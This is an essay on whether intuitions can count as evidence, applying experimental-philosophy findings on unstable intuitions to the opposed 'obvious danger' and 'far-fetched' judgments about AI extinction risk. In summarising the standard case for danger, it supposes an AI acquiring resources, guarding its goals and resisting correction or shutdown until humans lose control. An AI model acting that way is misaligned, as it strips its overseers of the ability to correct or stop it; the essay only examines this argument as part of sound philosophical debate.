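# The experimental-philosophy challenge to intuitions as evidence, applied to AI risk

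## Intuitions as evidence, and two opposed intuitions about AI danger

An intuition is a judgment that seems true to someone who has not consciously inferred it from an argument. For example, most readers immediately agree that torturing a sentient being for fun is wrong and that no square has five sides, but would struggle to say what they inferred these claims from. Philosophers have long treated intuitions as evidence for or against their theories. Since the early 2000s, experimental philosophers have run surveys to test how stable these judgments are, and some have concluded that other philosophers rely on them too freely.

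The worry extends beyond philosophy to any question that people settle by what seems obvious to them, including whether artificial intelligence (AI) could destroy humanity. Some people find it obvious that building machines smarter than humans is dangerous, while others find extinction by machine too far-fetched to take seriously. Both camps also offer arguments, but a strong intuition can settle the matter for people before they have examined the other side's arguments.

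### What an intuition is, and how it counts as evidence

Philosophers disagree about what kind of mental state an intuition is. The two examples above come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuition* (2012), which sets out the rival accounts. The American philosopher David Lewis held that intuitions "are simply opinions", some firmer than others. But a claim can still seem true to a person who has stopped believing it. In a paradox, several statements each seem true although they cannot all be. The false one may still seem true to someone who has identified it, much as two equal lines in an optical illusion still look unequal to someone who has measured them. For this reason, other philosophers treat an intuition as a distinct state, a seeming, which normally leads to belief but need not.

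The standard example of an intuition concerns a case that the philosopher Edmund Gettier published in 1963. Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get it, and also that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact, Smith himself will get the job, and he too has ten coins in his pocket, though he knows neither fact. His belief is therefore true, and he had good reason for it. Yet to most philosophers it seems that this belief does not amount to knowledge.

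That reaction counts against the theory that knowledge is justified true belief. Smith's belief is both true and justified, yet he seems not to know, so either the theory or the intuition is false.

When a theory conflicts with an intuition, philosophers usually give up the theory. They do not have to, because intuitions are defeasible evidence, meaning that other considerations can outweigh them. For example, functionalists hold that a mind is whatever performs the right functions. In one proposed counterexample, the citizens of China organise themselves to do everything a brain does, yet it seems that the nation as a whole would feel nothing. Few functionalists deny having that intuition, but they explain it away or amend the theory to fit it.

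Critics such as Herman Cappelen and Max Deutsch maintain that philosophers' conclusions about famous cases rest on arguments rather than intuitions. As Sytsma, Reuter and Willemsen (2026) describe the dispute in *Experimental Philosophy*, these critics find in Gettier's paper a short argument that Smith does not know because his belief is true only by coincidence. Their opponents ask why a coincidence should rule out knowledge, and suspect that the answer is another intuition.

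Ordinary speakers use the word "intuition" more loosely. They apply it when an experienced nurse senses that an infant has sepsis, or a firefighter senses where a fire will go next, without reasoning it out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes these hunches from the intuitions philosophers use. A judgment that smarter machines would be dangerous seems closer to the firefighter's hunch than to a verdict on Smith's coins, because it concerns how events would turn out. It is still an intuition in the looser sense if the person making it has no argument in mind.

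### Premises that people will not give up

Sometimes a person stops weighing an intuition against the other evidence and starts using it to judge the evidence. The British philosopher G. E. Moore supplied the model in the first half of the twentieth century. Sceptics had argued that nobody can know there is an external world. If they are right, Moore does not know that he has hands. Moore answered that he certainly did know it, and that the sceptics must therefore be wrong. The move has a simple form:

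> If all the premises of this argument are true, its conclusion is true.
> The conclusion is plainly false, so at least one of the premises is false.

Philosophers describe this reversal with the saying "one man's modus ponens is another man's modus tollens", which the writer Gwern explains in *One Man's Modus Ponens*. In modus ponens, a person accepts "if P, then Q" and P, and concludes Q. In modus tollens, a person accepts the same "if P, then Q" but denies Q, and concludes that P is false. Both inferences are valid, so the choice between them depends on whether the person is more confident that P is true or that Q is false.

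A fixed premise is a claim that someone holds so firmly that, like Moore, they reject any argument against it as having a false premise, even if they can't identify which one. This can be reasonable. For example, we know that a proof that one equals two contains an error before we find the line that divides by zero.

Rejecting an argument because its conclusion seems false can also keep a person from learning anything. In *Moorean Facts and Belief Revision, or Can the Skeptic Win?*, Kelly (2005) discusses Lewis's description of a Moorean fact as something we know better than the premises of any philosophical argument to the contrary. He asks when a person may refuse to accept the conclusion of an argument that looks flawless, and when refusing is dogmatic. Many philosophers lean towards refusing when the conclusion contradicts common sense. Kelly's *Common Sense as Evidence* quotes Kit Fine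 on an "age of post-Moorean modesty", in which philosophers doubt that their arguments could undermine what people ordinarily believe.

*Why Philosophy Can Overturn Common Sense* opposes this modesty, disputing both the idea that common-sense claims are more plausible than philosophical ones and Kelly's view that judgments about particular cases should win when they clash with general principles. McPherson (2009) accepts that Moore's own arguments have force but attributes that force to an imbalance in the indirect evidence on the two sides, and expects similar arguments to do less well in ethics. If that is right, someone who wants to treat a claim about AI as Moore treated the claim that he had hands would need more than Moore's certainty; they would need comparable backing for the claim.

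### The danger intuition and the dismissal intuition

The danger intuition is the judgment that building agents smarter than humans is obviously dangerous. Its plainest advocate is Nate Soares, president of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares (2025) urges people who share his fears to talk about AI as "an obvious serious threat". In the discussion beneath the essay, he adds that it is "just pretty crazy on its face" that people are building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, with very little idea of what they are doing.

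Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, also argue for the danger at book length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but even there they present the central judgment as simple. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they think most of the future is hard to predict but consider it "one easy call" that, by default, people who build superhuman AI will lose control of it.

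Both men use analogies that prompt the judgment quickly. Newport, in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, quotes Yudkowsky's comparison with builders who bear ants no ill will but kill them by putting up a skyscraper where their heap used to be. Soares opened a talk at Harvard in March 2026 by asking the audience to imagine mad scientists who say they are breeding incredibly intelligent razor crabs and plan to put them in charge of robots, factories and weapons. He told the audience that they might laugh at first, but should worry once the scientists showed progress, and certainly before the crabs won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He then showed headlines about AI models winning those medals. The Tech's *Nate Soares makes the case against artificial superintelligence* (2026) explains that the crabs illustrated the difference between a system that engineers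 design and one that they train. But a listener can feel alarmed without understanding that technical point. Soares concluded that "ignoring it right now is really stupid".

One respondent to Soares's essay, who also worries about AI, objected to treating contentious claims as obvious to the audience. This respondent had found it easier to persuade people that AI is a huge deal than that an AI might want to take what belongs to humans. Another was happy to call it obvious that there is a real threat to human survival, but rejected the claim in the book's title that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence. The intuition that AI is dangerous can therefore be quite modest, and someone can have it without finding the title's claim obvious.

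The dismissal intuition is the judgment that human extinction caused by AI is too far-fetched to take seriously. The laugh that Soares expected from his audience expresses it fairly well, as does the title of an essay on the AI companies by the computer scientist and author Cal Newport, *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*. Newport wants those companies to make useful products "instead of summoning an AI messiah". Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, put the judgment more soberly in a 2024 interview with the newspaper *El País*, calling the claim that AI systems could escape control and destroy humanity "to say the least, very unlikely and speculative" (quoted in Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025, *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*).

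Another respondent to Soares offered an explanation for such reactions that does not make them foolish. People regularly hear that they should take some remote possibility seriously because its consequences would be enormous. Nobody has time to work out the probabilities for every such claim, so people adopt rules of thumb that let them ignore them all. These rules filter out a great deal of nonsense, but also true warnings that sound like it.

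The two intuitions favor opposite conclusions about AI danger, but they don't strictly contradict each other. Someone could agree that superintelligence would be terribly dangerous if anyone built it and still be confident that nobody will. Soares reminds his audiences that the title of his book "starts with 'If.'" Newport regards superintelligence as a fairy tale but still thinks that the companies chasing it do harm.

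### How each side turns away the other's arguments

Swoboda and colleagues set out the usual argument for danger in five steps:

1. It is hard to say precisely what people want an AI to do, and a slightly wrong instruction can have perverse results. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and then could not eat.
2. Almost any goal gives an AI reason to keep itself running, acquire resources and protect the goal from change.
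3. An AI that can improve its own intelligence may pass human level and keep going, perhaps quickly.
4. When people notice that its goals are not what they intended and try to correct it or shut it down, it will probably resist.
5. If it is by then far more capable than they are, they will not regain control.

A person with the dismissal intuition can read this list, find no mistake in it, and still reject it. They may reason that extinction by AI is absurd, so one of the steps must be wrong, and it hardly matters which. Newport's "fairy tale" objection targets the superintelligence in the third step. Mitchell grants for the sake of argument that someone builds it, and objects to what follows: "I don't believe that it wouldn't care about our values". These may well be independent doubts with their own grounds, and the quotations don't prove that either author started by rejecting the conclusion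 and worked back. But a reader who did start there could take up either objection, or swap one for the other when challenged, without becoming any less certain that the conclusion is false.

Working backwards is particularly risky when more than one route leads to the conclusion. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen observes that many people find it implausible that a superintelligent AI would go rogue, and so mistakenly dismiss the whole risk to humanity. For Nielsen, the fundamental danger is that such systems would give power to whoever uses them and make dangerous technologies easier to create. Swoboda and colleagues likewise describe a second path to extinction, through accident or misuse, in which people use AI to develop new pathogens. This path doesn't require a machine to rebel, so someone who rejects the five steps because rebellious machines belong in films has given no reason to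 reject it.

The danger intuition can also be used to reject an argument for reassurance. Mitchell's remark suggests the argument that a system clever enough to overpower humanity would also care that killing people is wrong, so humanity has little to fear from it. A person who finds it obvious that smarter agents are dangerous can reply that this conclusion is false, and infer that cleverness does not bring concern for human values with it. They can infer this without having in mind any of the separate arguments for it.

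Expert disagreement can also be treated as confirming the danger. Many people would lower their confidence on learning that researchers are divided about the danger. Soares, in the discussion of his essay, counts the lack of a scientific consensus as a bad sign, because it indicates that researchers have come this far without understanding what they are making. He has a point about immature fields. Still, if both agreement and disagreement among experts would confirm the danger, expert opinion does little to test the belief.

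A milder policy is to consider reassuring arguments but hold them to a high standard. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio asks for "very strong evidence" before anyone concludes that there is nothing to worry about. Enough evidence could meet this demand, so it is not a fixed premise, and Bengio defends it by citing the basic case for danger and the size of the stakes. Someone with the dismissal intuition will want to put the burden of proof on the other side, arguing that extraordinary claims need extraordinary support, which leaves each side waiting for the other to produce the evidence.

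### Experimental philosophy

Experimental philosophers study the judgments that their colleagues used to take for granted. The field has scattered precursors, but according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science it became a self-aware programme only in the early 2000s, met heated opposition for about a decade, and has since joined the mainstream of philosophy. Researchers typically use questionnaires that present a short story based on a philosophical thought experiment and ask people for a verdict. Some studies examine behaviour instead of intuitions. To test Aristotle's assumption that studying ethics makes people better, Eric Schwitzgebel checked which philosophy books were missing from 32 academic libraries, and found that ethics books were more likely to be missing than other philosophy books.

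Researchers who do study intuitions as evidence have gone in two directions. Those in the positive programme want to use intuitions to understand concepts such as knowledge or free will, and think surveys do this better than one philosopher's introspection. Philosophers had often asserted, for instance, that ordinary people naturally think free will is impossible in a world where earlier causes settle everything. When Eddy Nahmias and colleagues asked them, most judged that a person who steals a necklace in such a world still acts freely. Later researchers have contested what this shows about free will, but both sides treat people's verdicts as worth collecting.

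Researchers in the negative programme ask whether the verdicts deserve that trust. They look for signs that a judgment depends on who is making it or on how the experimenter presents the case. Some of them, the restrictionists, argue from such findings that nobody should use an intuition of this sort as evidence until someone has shown that it is protected from irrelevant influences. Bach, in *On the Limitations and Criticism of Experimental Philosophy*, warns against exaggerating the split, since researchers in the negative programme want correct answers to philosophical questions as much as anyone. Most of them do not hold that every intuition is unreliable.

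Moore could be more certain that he had hands than of any premise in the sceptic's argument. But Soares and Newport are writing about something nobody has seen, and what seems obvious to one seems close to absurd to the other. Do these two intuitions deserve the weight people put on them?

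## The argument from unstable intuitions, step by step

The case for giving such intuitions less weight starts from survey findings. Alexander and Weinberg (2007), in *Analytic epistemology and experimental philosophy*, examined the pressure that these findings put on philosophers who use their reactions to thought experiments as evidence, and gave the restrictionist view its name. The argument for that view has four premises and a conclusion:

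1. People's intuitions about some kinds of question vary with factors such as the order of the cases, the wording of the question and the background of the person asked.
2. These factors have no bearing on which answers are true.
3. People who rely on the intuitions cannot tell from the inside when such a factor has swayed them.
4. Nobody should use a judgment as evidence if irrelevant factors may have swayed it and its user cannot tell whether they did.
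5. Therefore, people should stop using intuitions about these questions as evidence until they can protect them from the irrelevant factors.

Someone who accepts the conclusion can still believe that Smith does not know who will get the job, or that superintelligence would be dangerous, but they need a reason other than that the belief seems true. Bach notes that they can also escape this restriction by showing that the irrelevant factors never influenced their intuitions.

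### Where the premises could fail

Experimenters have reported many cases in which intuitions vary. Some prominent results have not held up, including an order effect. *The Stability of Philosophical Intuitions* (2019) describes the failed attempts to replicate it. But Horvath (2022), in *On the Role of Intuitions in Experimental Philosophy*, judges that most studies in the field replicate fairly well.

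We know less about how far the findings carry over to other people and other questions. Weinberg and Crowley (2009), in *Loose Constitutivity and Armchair Philosophy*, point out that the early experimenters tested mostly undergraduates and passers-by, whereas restrictionists wanted to draw conclusions about professional philosophers. They therefore had to assume that the two groups are alike in the relevant way. Applying the argument to AI also assumes that intuitions about AI are unstable in the same way as intuitions about the cases already tested. A change of wording might sway people's verdicts on whether to divert a runaway trolley that will kill five people towards one person instead, but it might not sway their verdicts on superintelligence. We need experiments about AI to find out.

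The claim that the factors are irrelevant is safest for something like typeface, which surely does not affect whether Smith knows who will get the job. But variation in intuitions is not always a fault. As Weinberg and Crowley note, intuitions about whether someone knows a fact ought to vary with the quality of that person's evidence. Bach gives less obvious examples. Reading one case may teach people something they apply to the next. People from one culture may have had more exposure to whatever leads to accurate views about how names refer. Even a hard-to-read typeface could improve judgments by making readers slow down and think.

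Experimental philosophers often respond by asking for evidence that the factor helps. Bach thinks this demand is unfair when nobody could supply the evidence. A researcher can test financial advisers by comparing their predictions with what the market did, but there is no such record of which theory of knowledge is true.

Still, these possibilities only partly defend relying on intuitions. Suppose reading a clear case of knowledge first does teach people something. Then people who read the cases in the other order were wrong more often, and a philosopher who happened to think of the cases in that order may have made the same mistake. The philosopher still needs to find out which order helps.

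Sometimes the two versions are different questions. In some trolley studies, experimenters replaced "John" with "you" as the person who must act. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, doubts that this change is morally irrelevant, because readers know far more about their own motives and abilities than about John's. Questions about AI can also differ in substance. Someone can think, without contradiction, that AI could cause human extinction and that it will not do so this century.

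The remaining claim is that people cannot detect this influence by introspection. Ernest Sosa and Timothy Williamson have each suggested that intuitions are safe if philosophers use them carefully. Weinberg and Crowley reply that the dispute is over whether philosophers know how to be careful in the right way. George Bealer proposed that genuine intuitions have a distinctive feel, but Sosa and Williamson, who both rely on intuitions, say they find no such feel in their own. Weinberg and Crowley could not agree with each other about what having an intuition is like. More reflection does not seem to help either, since Horvath cites experiments in which irrelevant factors swayed more reflective people no less than others.

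There may be partial signs, however. Demaree-Cotton points to psychological research in which framing effects shrank or vanished when people had strong attitudes on a subject such as abortion. If this holds for AI, people who are certain about the danger could predict that a new wording would not change their minds, but they still would not know whether they were right.

### How much error instability proves

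If people give different answers to what is really the same question, and that question has only one right answer, some of their answers must be wrong. We can work out a minimum error rate without knowing which answer is right.

Suppose that experimenters put two versions of a yes-or-no question to two groups of equal size. Let p be the share who say yes to one version, and q the share who say yes to the other. If the right answer is yes, the people who said no are wrong, so the error rates are 1 − p and 1 − q. If the right answer is no, the error rates are p and q. Either way, the two rates differ by |p − q|, the gap between the groups. Since neither rate can be below zero, the higher one must be at least |p − q|, and the average must be at least half of that:

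> average error rate ≥ |p − q| / 2

For example, Demaree-Cotton describes an experiment by Haidt and Baron about Nick, who lies to Kathy about a likely defect in the car he is selling her. When people first read a version in which Kathy was a stranger to Nick, and later one in which she was his friend, 88% rated the lie to the friend as worse. When they read the versions in the opposite order, 66% did. The gap is 22 percentage points, so the average error rate was at least 11%.

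The true error rate must have been higher. If lying to a friend really is worse, 12% of one group and 34% of the other were wrong, an average of 23%. If it is not worse, an average of 77% were wrong. Most of this error comes from disagreement among people who read the versions in the same order, rather than from the order effect.

The minimum is therefore often low, and it can never exceed 50%, because the gap cannot exceed 100 points. Instability alone, however great, cannot prove that people do worse than a coin toss.

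This matters for the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong's argument that framing effects make moral intuitions too unreliable to be justified without support from other beliefs. He set no exact threshold, but thought that a 45% chance of error was clearly too high. Demaree-Cotton objected that he had shown that framing affects moral intuitions, but not that the effect is large enough to support his conclusion. Among the statistically significant effects she collected, the average gap was about 20 points and the largest was 40. She took a 20-point gap to mean that about four people in five would have given the same answer under either version, and was inclined to think this was reliable enough to justify some initial trust. By the formula above, a 20-point gap guarantees an error rate of at least 10%, and it would take a 90-point gap to guarantee 45%.

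She is right that framing effects alone need not make intuitions unreliable. But her 80% measures how stable the answers are, and stable answers can be wrong. If everyone gave the same false answer to both versions, the gap between them would be zero.

Comparing two groups can also understate the instability, because it measures only the net change. If 30 out of 100 people would switch from yes to no under the new wording and 10 would switch from no to yes, the gap between the groups would be 20 points, although 40 people would have switched. Each of those 40 is wrong under one of the two wordings, so the minimum average error is 20%, not the 10% implied by the gap. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argue that comparisons between groups cannot give an accurate estimate by themselves. They tested the same people under different framings for four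 types of framing effect, and concluded that the results strengthened the case against the reliability of some moral judgments.

Outside the laboratory, several influences may act at once. If three independent influences each had a 20% chance of determining someone's answer, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. Demaree-Cotton raised this worry herself but knew of no study measuring how such influences combine.

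Framing can also weaken or strengthen an intuition without reversing it. *Reliable but not home free?* (2016) presents this as a problem for moral philosophy even if people's yes-or-no verdicts are fairly stable. This matters especially for AI because people who agree that extinction is possible may still disagree about whether its probability is tiny or substantial.

There is a similar minimum for numerical estimates. Suppose that people estimate some quantity as a under one wording and as b under another, where a is the larger and both are above zero. Call the true value t. If t lies between the estimates, one is too high by a factor of a/t and the other too low by a factor of t/b. Multiplied together, these factors equal a/b, so they cannot both be smaller than its square root. If t lies outside the range, the estimate farther from it is wrong by a factor of more than a/b, which is worse.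 Either way:

> the larger error factor ≥ √(a/b)

Suppose a group puts the probability of some catastrophe at 10% under one wording and 0.1% under another. The first estimate is 100 times the second, so at least one must differ by a factor of ten or more from the probability that the available evidence supports. If the evidence supports 1%, both estimates are off by a factor of ten. If it supports 10%, the lower estimate is 100 times too small. The calculation gives no reason to prefer either estimate, so it doesn't show whether people exaggerate the danger or are complacent about it. But someone whose estimate moves this much should not claim to be accurate to within a factor of two unless they know which wording to trust.

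Even if we knew a source's error rate, that alone would not settle how far to trust it. *Experimental Philosophy, Noisy Intuitions, and Messy Inferences* (Weinberg 2016) compares two imaginary devices for telling acids from bases. One is right 51% of the time, but its errors are random and independent. A chemist can test the same sample repeatedly and go with the majority, which would be right about 95% of the time after 6,800 readings. The other device is right 95% of the time but always repeats its first reading of a sample, so testing again is useless. If the chemist needs correct readings of 15 different samples to choose the right theory, the chance of getting them all with this second device is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%.

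Weinberg thinks philosophers are in the second chemist's position, with intuitions that may be mostly right but not accurate enough for choosing among the theories that remain. Anyone who needs several intuitive judgments about AI to be true at once has a similar problem. If five judgments each have an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is 77%. Asking more people will help only if their mistakes are independent, and a thousand people who read the same slanted question may all make the same mistake.

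### The objection that perception and memory would fail too

Perception and memory also make mistakes and are influenced by irrelevant factors. A straight stick looks bent in water, and people confidently remember things that did not happen. If such failings disqualified a source of evidence, nobody could trust their eyes, and restrictionists could not trust their own reading of the survey results.

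The argument might undermine itself. Horvath reports the worry that the restrictionists' principles about evidence rest on intuitions about cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly says that intuition seems to be the only support for claims about what justifies a belief. It adds that most of a person's intuitions do not conflict, so a conflict between some of them may be a reason to suspend judgment only about those.

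One way to limit the challenge is to apply it only to some intuitions. Weinberg directed his criticism at those about "esoteric, unusual, far-fetched, or generally outlandish" cases, and not at everyday judgments, such as that this is a chair or that a neighbour knows the time. Horvath finds it hard to draw this line without being arbitrary, but suggests that restrictionists could identify the suspect judgments by their role in philosophical arguments. Superintelligence probably counts as unusual wherever the line is drawn, since nobody has met such an agent. People on both sides of the AI risk debate try to make it familiar by comparing it with builders on an ant heap or with a fairy tale, but then they have to defend the comparison.

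Weinberg's more ambitious reply, in a paper of 2007, accepts that every source of evidence makes mistakes. What matters, on this view, is whether its users can find the mistakes and correct for them. He called a source "hopeful" to the extent that they can, and gave four marks of such a source, which Perrin, in *The Failure of Hope as an Epistemic Standard*, explains mainly through the example of eyesight:

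1. Outside corroboration: other sources can confirm its results. Someone who sees a glass of wine can also touch the glass and smell the wine.
2. Internal coherence: it gives matching results when one person uses it repeatedly and when different people use it.
3. Detectable margins of error: its users can recognise the conditions in which it works badly. People know that they see poorly in fog or in the dark.
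4. A theory of how it works: scientists can explain how it produces its results, as they can to a large extent for vision.

Weinberg thought philosophers' use of intuitions did badly on all four. There may be nothing outside philosophy to check the results against. Surveys had found that people from different backgrounds disagreed about Gettier's cases. Philosophers had no standard way to report how tentative an intuition was, or to tell when a case was too strange to judge by intuition. They also lacked a good psychological account of where intuitions come from. He counted intuitions in logic and mathematics as hopeful, because people can check them against one another and scientists use the results successfully. He also held that hopefulness depends largely on how people use a source, so philosophers could in principle improve their practice without acquiring better intuitions.

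Perrin objects that perception fails most of these tests too. A colour-blind person and a normally sighted one disagree about the colour of a fire engine. We check our senses mainly by using our senses. We do not always notice when we misperceive something, while philosophers sometimes notice that an intuition is weak or unclear. People were right to trust their eyes long before anyone could explain how vision works.

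This last point is a persuasive reason not to make a scientific theory a strict requirement. The fire engine is a weaker example, because colour-blindness is an error that people have learned to detect with a simple test, and an instrument that measures wavelengths can settle what light the engine reflects. Seeger, in *The Critique from Experimental Philosophy*, also reads Weinberg less strictly than Perrin does. On Seeger's reading, a source needs all or most of the marks to a sufficient degree, so perception can lack one and still qualify.

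Seeger raises a different problem, about what counts as outside corroboration. If a separate source must confirm each result directly, as touch confirms sight, then basic logical intuitions fail, because nothing except intuition directly confirms that a statement implies its own double negation. But if it is enough for people to use the results successfully elsewhere, as Weinberg argued in defending mathematics, then philosophical intuitions may count as corroborated too. Courts rely on judgments about causation and responsibility, and biologists have benefited from the philosopher Elliott Sober's distinction between a trait that natural selection favours and one that merely comes along with it.

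The biological example is more convincing, because biologists can check whether the distinction helps explain what they observe. A court, by contrast, can apply a mistaken idea of responsibility for centuries without anything going visibly wrong. In *Intuitions, evidence and hopefulness*, Brown (2013) also finds significant problems in Weinberg's account, and concludes that experimental philosophers had not yet shown that their surveys raise a difficulty for philosophical intuitions in particular.

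Intuitions about AI are in one respect easier to check than intuitions about knowledge, because many of them imply predictions that events can confirm or refute. But nobody would survive human extinction to correct their judgment.

### Cummins's demand for calibration

In 1998, nearly a decade before Weinberg's paper, the philosopher Robert Cummins asked how anyone could check intuitions against the facts. His example was Galileo's telescope. When Galileo reported mountains on the moon, his opponents could fairly ask whether the telescope had produced them. Cummins thought the proper response was to point it at objects of known size, shape and distance and see what distortions it introduced. Checking a source against independently known answers in this way is called calibration.

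The demand for calibration does not depend on any survey. Irikefe explains in *The Calibration Challenge to Philosophical Intuitions* that restrictionists use experimental evidence to argue that intuitions are unsuitable, whereas Cummins objects that nobody has shown that they are accurate. His objection therefore applies even to intuitions that never change, including a false answer that everyone gives however the question is worded.

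Cummins argued that philosophical intuitions could not pass a calibration test. The test would require answers about the same subject matter that did not come from intuition or any other source that itself needed calibrating. Testing intuitions only on cases where everyone already agreed would be pointless, so the answers would have to come from a complete theory of the subject. But someone with a complete theory of knowledge, for example, could use it to decide every case and would no longer need intuitions, so Cummins concluded that intuition "can be calibrated only when it is not needed".

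Irikefe replies that eyesight could not pass this test either. When an eye specialist asks a patient to read letters from a chart, the specialist relies on their own eyes to know what the letters are. Another specialist may have tested those eyes, but at some point someone relied on untested eyesight. Galileo's telescope has the same problem, because people learned the sizes and distances of the test objects through their senses. Cummins's conditions are too strict if they rule out the example he used to explain calibration.

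Weinberg and several colleagues proposed a more modest version of Cummins's demand in 2012 and called it extrapolative calibration. They thought Cummins had underestimated the resources for checking intuitions, but that none of the available strategies would yet work in philosophy. Irikefe argues that philosophers can already meet this milder demand.

The telescope also illustrates the risk of extrapolation. According to the philosopher Edouard Machery, whom Irikefe quotes, Galileo's telescope was tested on towers and other objects on earth, but never on known mountains on the moon. Opponents such as Martin Horky exploited this gap, since an instrument that works on towers might mislead people about the sky. Similarly, someone who has judged people, animals and companies well might misjudge machines smarter than any human.

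## How stable philosophical intuitions have turned out to be

The restrictionist argument starts from the claim that intuitions vary with irrelevant factors. The best-known evidence for this claim came from a few experiments, published between 2001 and 2008, on people without philosophical training. When researchers repeated those experiments, usually with many more participants, most of the effects shrank or vanished. But order and wording still change people's judgments about some moral dilemmas.

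### Culture, gender and thinking style

In *Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions* (2001), Weinberg, Nichols and Stich argued that much of the theory of knowledge would be in trouble if certain hypotheses about people's intuitions were true, and offered evidence for some of those hypotheses. They surveyed undergraduates at Rutgers University in New Jersey. According to *Experimental Challenges to Intuition, Pt. 1* (2007), the students read short stories, chose between two answers, and reported whether they were of Western, East Asian or Indian subcontinental descent.

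One story resembles Gettier's case of the ten coins. Bob's friend Jill has driven a Buick for many years, so Bob thinks that she drives an American car. He doesn't know that thieves have taken the Buick and that Jill has replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. The students had to decide whether Bob really knows that Jill drives an American car or only believes it. More than 70% of the Western students answered that he only believes it, as most philosophers would. But 56% of the East Asian students and 61% of the Indian students answered that he really knows.

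If this cultural difference over Gettier cases had held up, a philosopher who called the Gettier intuition obvious would have been describing the majority view in one culture. Weinberg and colleagues wrote that "the jury is still out". In 2015, Hamid Seyedsayamdost and, separately, Minsun Kim and Yuan Yuan reported that they could not reproduce the difference. *Gettier Across Cultures*, by Edouard Machery and several co-authors, still described the research as far from conclusive. *The Gettier Intuition from South America to Asia* (Machery, Stich and colleagues, 2017) then compared verdicts across a much wider range of countries. Joshua Knobe's review of the field, *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across Both Demographic Groups and Situations* (2021), counts the difference among the early claims that later studies overturned.

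Krzysztof Sękowski and colleagues replicated one difference from the 2001 experiments. They asked participants whether a zoo visitor who sees a zebra knows that it is not a mule painted to look like one. Indian participants were again more willing than Americans to say that he does.

Culture also seemed to affect intuitions about names. In 2004, Machery and three co-authors adapted a story by the philosopher Saul Kripke. In the story, all John has heard about Gödel is that he proved a famous theorem. But a man called Schmidt actually proved it, and Gödel got hold of the manuscript and took the credit. When John says "Gödel", is he talking about the man who proved the theorem or the man who took the credit?

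On the descriptivist theory, a name refers to whoever fits the description speakers associate with it, so John is talking about Schmidt. On the causal-historical theory, a name refers to the person originally given it, through the chain of speakers who passed it on, so John is talking about Gödel. Most philosophers answer Gödel. In the 2004 experiment, Western participants were divided, but they chose Gödel nearly twice as often as East Asian participants, most of whom chose Schmidt.

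Noah van Dongen and colleagues later combined the studies on this question. Using their data, Knobe calculated that 56% of Western participants and 45% of Asian participants gave the causal-historical answer, across all the stories researchers had tried. He accepts that the cultural difference is real, but it is much smaller than it first appeared. It also varies from story to story, and in some stories Asian participants gave the causal-historical answer more often than Western participants did.

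People disagree far more within each culture than between the two. By the formula in the previous section, an 11-point gap between the cultures guarantees an average error rate of only 5.5%. But if the question has a single right answer, about half of the participants got it wrong, whichever theory is correct. Restrictionists focused on the difference between groups, though the disagreement within each group was stronger evidence of error.

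Ivar Hannikainen and colleagues also found no significant difference between world regions in intuitions about free will. They described a universe in which earlier causes determine everything that happens, and asked people in many countries whether anyone there could have free will. Overall, 47% said yes and 53% said no. Studies have also mostly failed to find differences between men's and women's philosophical intuitions. Toni Adleberg and colleagues tested 14 cases in which earlier authors had suspected a gender difference, and found one only in a case about a brain in a vat.

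People's thinking style makes more difference to their intuitions than their culture or gender. Psychologists measure it with puzzles whose tempting answer is wrong. In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In Hannikainen's study, 42% of the people who scored lowest on such puzzles said that free will was impossible in the imaginary universe, compared with 63% of those who scored highest.

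This 21-point gap is larger than the cultural gap over names, but it is weaker evidence for restrictionists because thinking style may be relevant to whether an intuition is correct. People who catch their own mistakes on puzzles may also catch them in philosophy. Knobe suggests that such a correlation could help philosophers decide which of two conflicting intuitions to trust, though he leaves open whether that inference works.

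### The order of cases

The most influential order effect concerned the Truetemp case, which the philosopher Keith Lehrer devised against reliabilism, the theory that knowledge is true belief from a sufficiently reliable process. *The instability of philosophical intuitions* (Swain, Alexander and Weinberg, 2008) used a version in which a falling rock rewires a man's brain, without his knowing it, so that his estimates of the temperature are always right. A few weeks later he comes to believe, correctly, that his room is 71 degrees. Reliabilists should say he knows the temperature, but Lehrer thought he clearly does not.

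The experimenters asked students how far they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 5, that the man knows. Students who read his story first gave an average rating of 2.8. The average was 2.4 among students who first read a clear case of knowledge, in which a chemistry professor learns from a leading journal that two disinfectants produce a poisonous gas. A third group first read about a man who gets a "special feeling" that a coin will land heads, and is right half the time. The man with the rewired brain looked better informed by comparison, and his average rating rose to 3.2.

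Swain and colleagues pointed out that Lehrer's book discusses clear examples of knowledge just before it introduces the Truetemp case. Lehrer might have unintentionally made his readers less willing to say that the man in the case knows the temperature.

The statistical evidence was weak, however. Researchers usually call a result significant if a difference at least that large would arise less than 5% of the time when the factor has no effect. Knobe notes that the main results fell close to this threshold, at 4.8%, 4.3% and 5.4%, and that results like these seldom hold up when a study is repeated. He still found the study completely convincing when he first read it, because it fitted so well with other findings of the time.

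Adrian Ziółkowski tried three times to reproduce the effect, once in Polish, and failed each time. He and several colleagues then ran a larger test with 1,626 participants. The average rating was about 3.5 after either the professor's story or the coin story, compared with 3.6 for people who read the Truetemp case alone. The gap between the two orders, originally 0.8 points, was less than 0.1.

Tests with yes-or-no answers have been less consistent. In one, 57% of people who first read the coin story said that the man knows, compared with 39% of those who read his story alone. In another, which used almost exactly Lehrer's wording, the figures were 68% and 61%, which was not a significant difference. Order may therefore matter for some versions of the case, but the Truetemp effect is too doubtful to support a general argument against intuitions.

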